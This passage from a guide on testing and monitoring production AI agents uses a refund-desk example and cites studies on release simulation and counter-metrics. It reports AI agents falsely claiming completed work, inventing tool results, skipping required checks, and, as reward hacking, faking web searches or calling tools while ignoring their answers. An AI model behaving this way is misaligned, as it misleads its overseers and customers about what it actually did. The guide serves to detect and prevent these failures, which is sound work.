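A prompt change is the easiest fix to try, but it may not fully solve the problem. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production* cites a test in which a warning about untrustworthy material reduced one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. An instruction can also have side effects, like the length limit that reduced Claude Code's quality despite weeks of testing.

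A clearer error message helps by giving the agent a sensible next step. For example, "Eligibility unknown: do not refund; try again or transfer to a person" is more useful than "Error 504". The status flag that reduced invented answers after failed lookups worked similarly.

For a payment, a hard check is safer. The refund service itself rejects any call without a valid eligibility result. Suppose the refund desk adds such a check after the two earlier changes. The agent still makes about 30 premature calls per 2,500, but the service blocks all of them. In 24 cases the agent then runs the eligibility check, and in six it transfers the customer to a person. No refunds are now paid without an eligibility check, although the agent attempts them as often as before. The team should therefore report blocked attempts separately, and count repeated attempts on the same item once. If refunds without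 an eligibility check reappear, the hard check has failed or the agent has found another way to pay.

A hard check also can't correct a decision based on the wrong information. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of an agent that should update the address on account 123 but follows a typo in a support ticket and updates account 132. The update succeeds because the agent has permission to edit both accounts. To catch this error, the software must compare the action with what the customer approved.

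When the order of steps never changes, Nubank's engineers go further and combine the steps into a single tool, so the agent can't call them in the wrong order or lose a result between them. The refund desk could similarly have the refund tool run the eligibility check itself. That would leave no skipped checks or blocked attempts to count, only refunds that the tool rejects. Giving the agent the procedure one step at a time is less strict, but it more than doubled the cost per run in the experiments described earlier.

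The effects of changing the model are harder to predict than those of any other remedy. When Nubank tested GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1, the new model stopped looking up customer information before replying, because the prompt didn't explicitly require it and only GPT-4.1 had inferred it from context. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then had lower failure rates on every measure except conciseness. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break existing agents, so some teams keep an old model running alongside the new one. After a model change, a team needs a new baseline for every count.

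### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether a later change has brought back an old failure. Ordinary software tests often miss such failures in agents. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent with more than 300 tests. None of the tests ran the agent on representative coding tasks or limited its use of tools. Releases that made the agent noticeably worse passed them all, though the paper doesn't claim that this gap was the only cause.

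In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) turn an agent's past runs into three kinds of test. For the refund desk, they might be:

- an outcome test, which requires a refund of $38.50 for the leaking kettle;
- a trace test, which requires an eligibility check on the kettle before the refund;
- a negative test, which fails if the agent passes the invented product code KT-200.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent's revised search procedure ranked documents better but no longer removed duplicates. The answers were still correct when there were no duplicates, so only a trace test exposed the problem.

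Yi and colleagues applied their tests to systems that rewrite their own instructions and tools. The tests raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points, while accuracy on new tasks fell by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Harmful changes got through at a rate of 9% when the tests stayed fixed while the system repaired a proposed change, and 24% when the tests were written to fit the change. Requiring an exact match with old output also worked poorly, because it rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

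Agents vary from run to run, so one successful attempt proves little. If an agent skips the check half the time on a certain order, it will pass a single test half the time, but five attempts have a 97% chance of exposing the failure. Repeated runs can be expensive, so *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes reusing production traces for the checks that don't require a new run. Old traces are useful for testing a new detector, but they can't show what a changed agent would do.

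*AgentLens* (2026) describes a production system that automates the comparison. It runs every new version of a coding agent on a set of tasks and flags statistically significant differences from a reference version. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) automates more of the loop. It groups failures from production, decides which ones training could fix, tests the deployed model again to confirm that the weakness is systematic, and then trains and checks a new version.

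### Simulating a release

Regression tests only cover failures that the team has already seen. To find new ones, OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), explain the method:

1. Choose a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, after removing personal details.
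2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use AI judges to measure the rate of each known kind.
5. After release, measure the real rates with the same judges and compare them with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast the behaviour of each of the last three by simulation, using conversations from the release before it. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, also covered 13 of these changes. The simulation was right about 12 of them and the older tests about seven.

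Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but assuming that nothing would change could also produce a high correlation, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than that assumption on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it did better on eight of 11.

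The results were mixed for the behaviours closest to the three coarse counts. The table gives flags per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting information as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Falsely claiming to have completed the work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
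| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which would have been a useful warning. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, when in fact they increased. Its worst forecast was for browser misuse, which it underestimated by a factor of 21.

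The researchers made their final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. They later corrected two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation over the alternatives. The rates are uncorrected flag rates from AI judges.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find the source of the errors. Any difference from the real rates then had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

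### The problem of tool results

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tool results depend on files, databases and services that keep changing. It is often impossible to reconstruct them all, and connecting an untested model to live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent plausible tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees.

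A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated version of the same run and had to identify the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator also had the original run, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. But the simulator and the judge used the same model, so the judge may have missed flaws that a different model would catch. Simulated results can also be realistic but incorrect.

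This is a particular problem for counting skipped steps. If the old agent never checked the kettle's eligibility, its trace contains no eligibility result. When a new agent runs the check, the simulator has to make up the result, and these are the runs that matter most. A refund desk would do better to replay requests against a test copy of its order database, with payments disabled.

Customers' replies cause a similar problem in longer conversations, because a recorded "yes" makes no sense if the new agent asks a different question. OpenAI simulates only the next response, and in early experiments saw no meaningful benefit from simulating more, but a refund often takes several messages. Luo and Gao use a language model to play the customer. The model has to make every request from the original conversation, add no new ones, and answer questions only with facts from the record. They caution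 that these rules don't make the simulated customer equivalent to a real one.

### Staged releases and A/B tests

In a staged release, a small share of customers gets the new version first. Nubank starts with 1% to 5% of its traffic and tracks measures such as errors, customer satisfaction and transfers to human staff. An A/B test randomly assigns customers to two versions and compares the results.

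| | Simulation | Staged release | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers at risk | None | A few at first | Everyone who gets the new version |
| Tool results and replies | Recorded or simulated | Real | Real |
| Best use | Finding new failures before release | Stopping a serious fault early | Measuring the effect of a change |
| Main weakness | Unrealistic tools and replies | Too few runs to detect modest changes | Exposes many customers to a bad version |

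The methods work best in that order, but small companies may get little from a staged release. At 2,500 refunds a week, a 1% release covers only 25. If the new agent skips 6% of its eligibility checks, there is a 21% chance that those 25 runs will contain no skipped checks. A refund desk of this size would need to start with a larger share, or have people approve the new agent's first few hundred refunds. Simulation can also miss rare failures. As Williams and colleagues note, a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million.

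Nubank's results suggest that offline tests can predict how customers will react. Versions of its card-delivery agent with larger reductions in failure rates also had larger gains in customer satisfaction. The best versions cut the average failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the satisfaction score by 37 points. However, there were only 11 versions, each building on earlier ones, and the team had used the same tests to reject unpromising candidates. The results are good evidence for Nubank's tests, but they don't show that other companies' failure counts would predict satisfaction equally well.

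### When a count becomes a target

A count becomes less reliable once people or software try to lower it. An agent that earns credit for calling the eligibility tool may learn to call it and ignore the answer. ChatGPT did something similar when it used its browser for arithmetic but behaved as if it had searched the web, so it would have passed a rule that only required a browser call. OpenAI classifies this behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to encourage.

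Teams can do the same without intending to deceive. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise customers' satisfaction with its AI agent by transferring difficult cases to people. Doing so would probably lower the count of skipped steps too. A team can also narrow the definition of what it counts, exclude awkward runs or keep adjusting the prompt until the known examples pass.

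One safeguard is to pair each count with another that gets worse if someone takes the easy way out.

| Count to reduce | Easy way to reduce it | Counter-metric |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped eligibility checks | Call the tool and ignore the answer | Refunds paid on items the tool reported as ineligible |
| Skipped eligibility checks | Refuse or transfer more requests | Share of eligible requests that end in a refund without a transfer |
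| Assumed facts | Ask the customer about everything | Needless questions |
| Contradictions | Stop mentioning amounts | Share of refund messages that give the amount |

A team can also test directly whether the agent uses what it reads. In a test environment, the team can change the eligibility result from "eligible" to "not eligible" and run the same request again. If the agent still tries to pay the refund, the check had no effect on its decision. The same test works for a coding agent that opens files before editing them, if the team changes a relevant detail in the file.

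Counter-metrics can have faulty detectors too, so people need to label a random sample that the developers don't use for tuning. Luo and Gao describe an AI judge at Meta that had been in production for over a year without such a check. Its individual parts seemed to work acceptably, but when auditors first compared its verdicts on live conversations with their own, it was no better than chance at detecting the agent's failures.

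The net detection rate is a detector's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which is the divisor in the Rogan–Gladen formula. It is zero for a detector that provides no information and one for a perfect detector. If sensitivity and specificity stay constant, the change in the flagged rate equals the change in the true rate multiplied by the net detection rate.

Meta's judge started at −0.02 and reached 0.55 after several rounds of auditing and revision. At 0.55, a fall in the true failure rate from 6% to 3% would still appear as a fall of only 1.65 percentage points. At −0.02, the measured rate would hardly have changed if a team had halved or doubled its failures.

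The reviewers need checking too. At Meta, the first reviewer labels a conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, and a more experienced reviewer settles any disagreement. Meta also mixes examples with known answers into the reviewers' normal work without telling them. These tests led to more than 70 changes in who reviewed what. On one product, investigating poor results raised the share of information gaps that reviewers caught from 24% to 81%. Meta tests new versions of the judge against a separate, fixed set of expert labels.

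The team should renew the hidden sample regularly, because developers gradually learn what it contains and customers' requests change. Luo and Gao recommend remeasuring the detector's accuracy after any change to the product, the traffic, the labelling instructions, the judge's prompt or its underlying model. For the refund desk, two people who can't see the script's flags could label 200 random refunds each quarter and after every major change. If they start finding skipped checks that the script misses, the team should update the script and recalculate the baseline from old traces.
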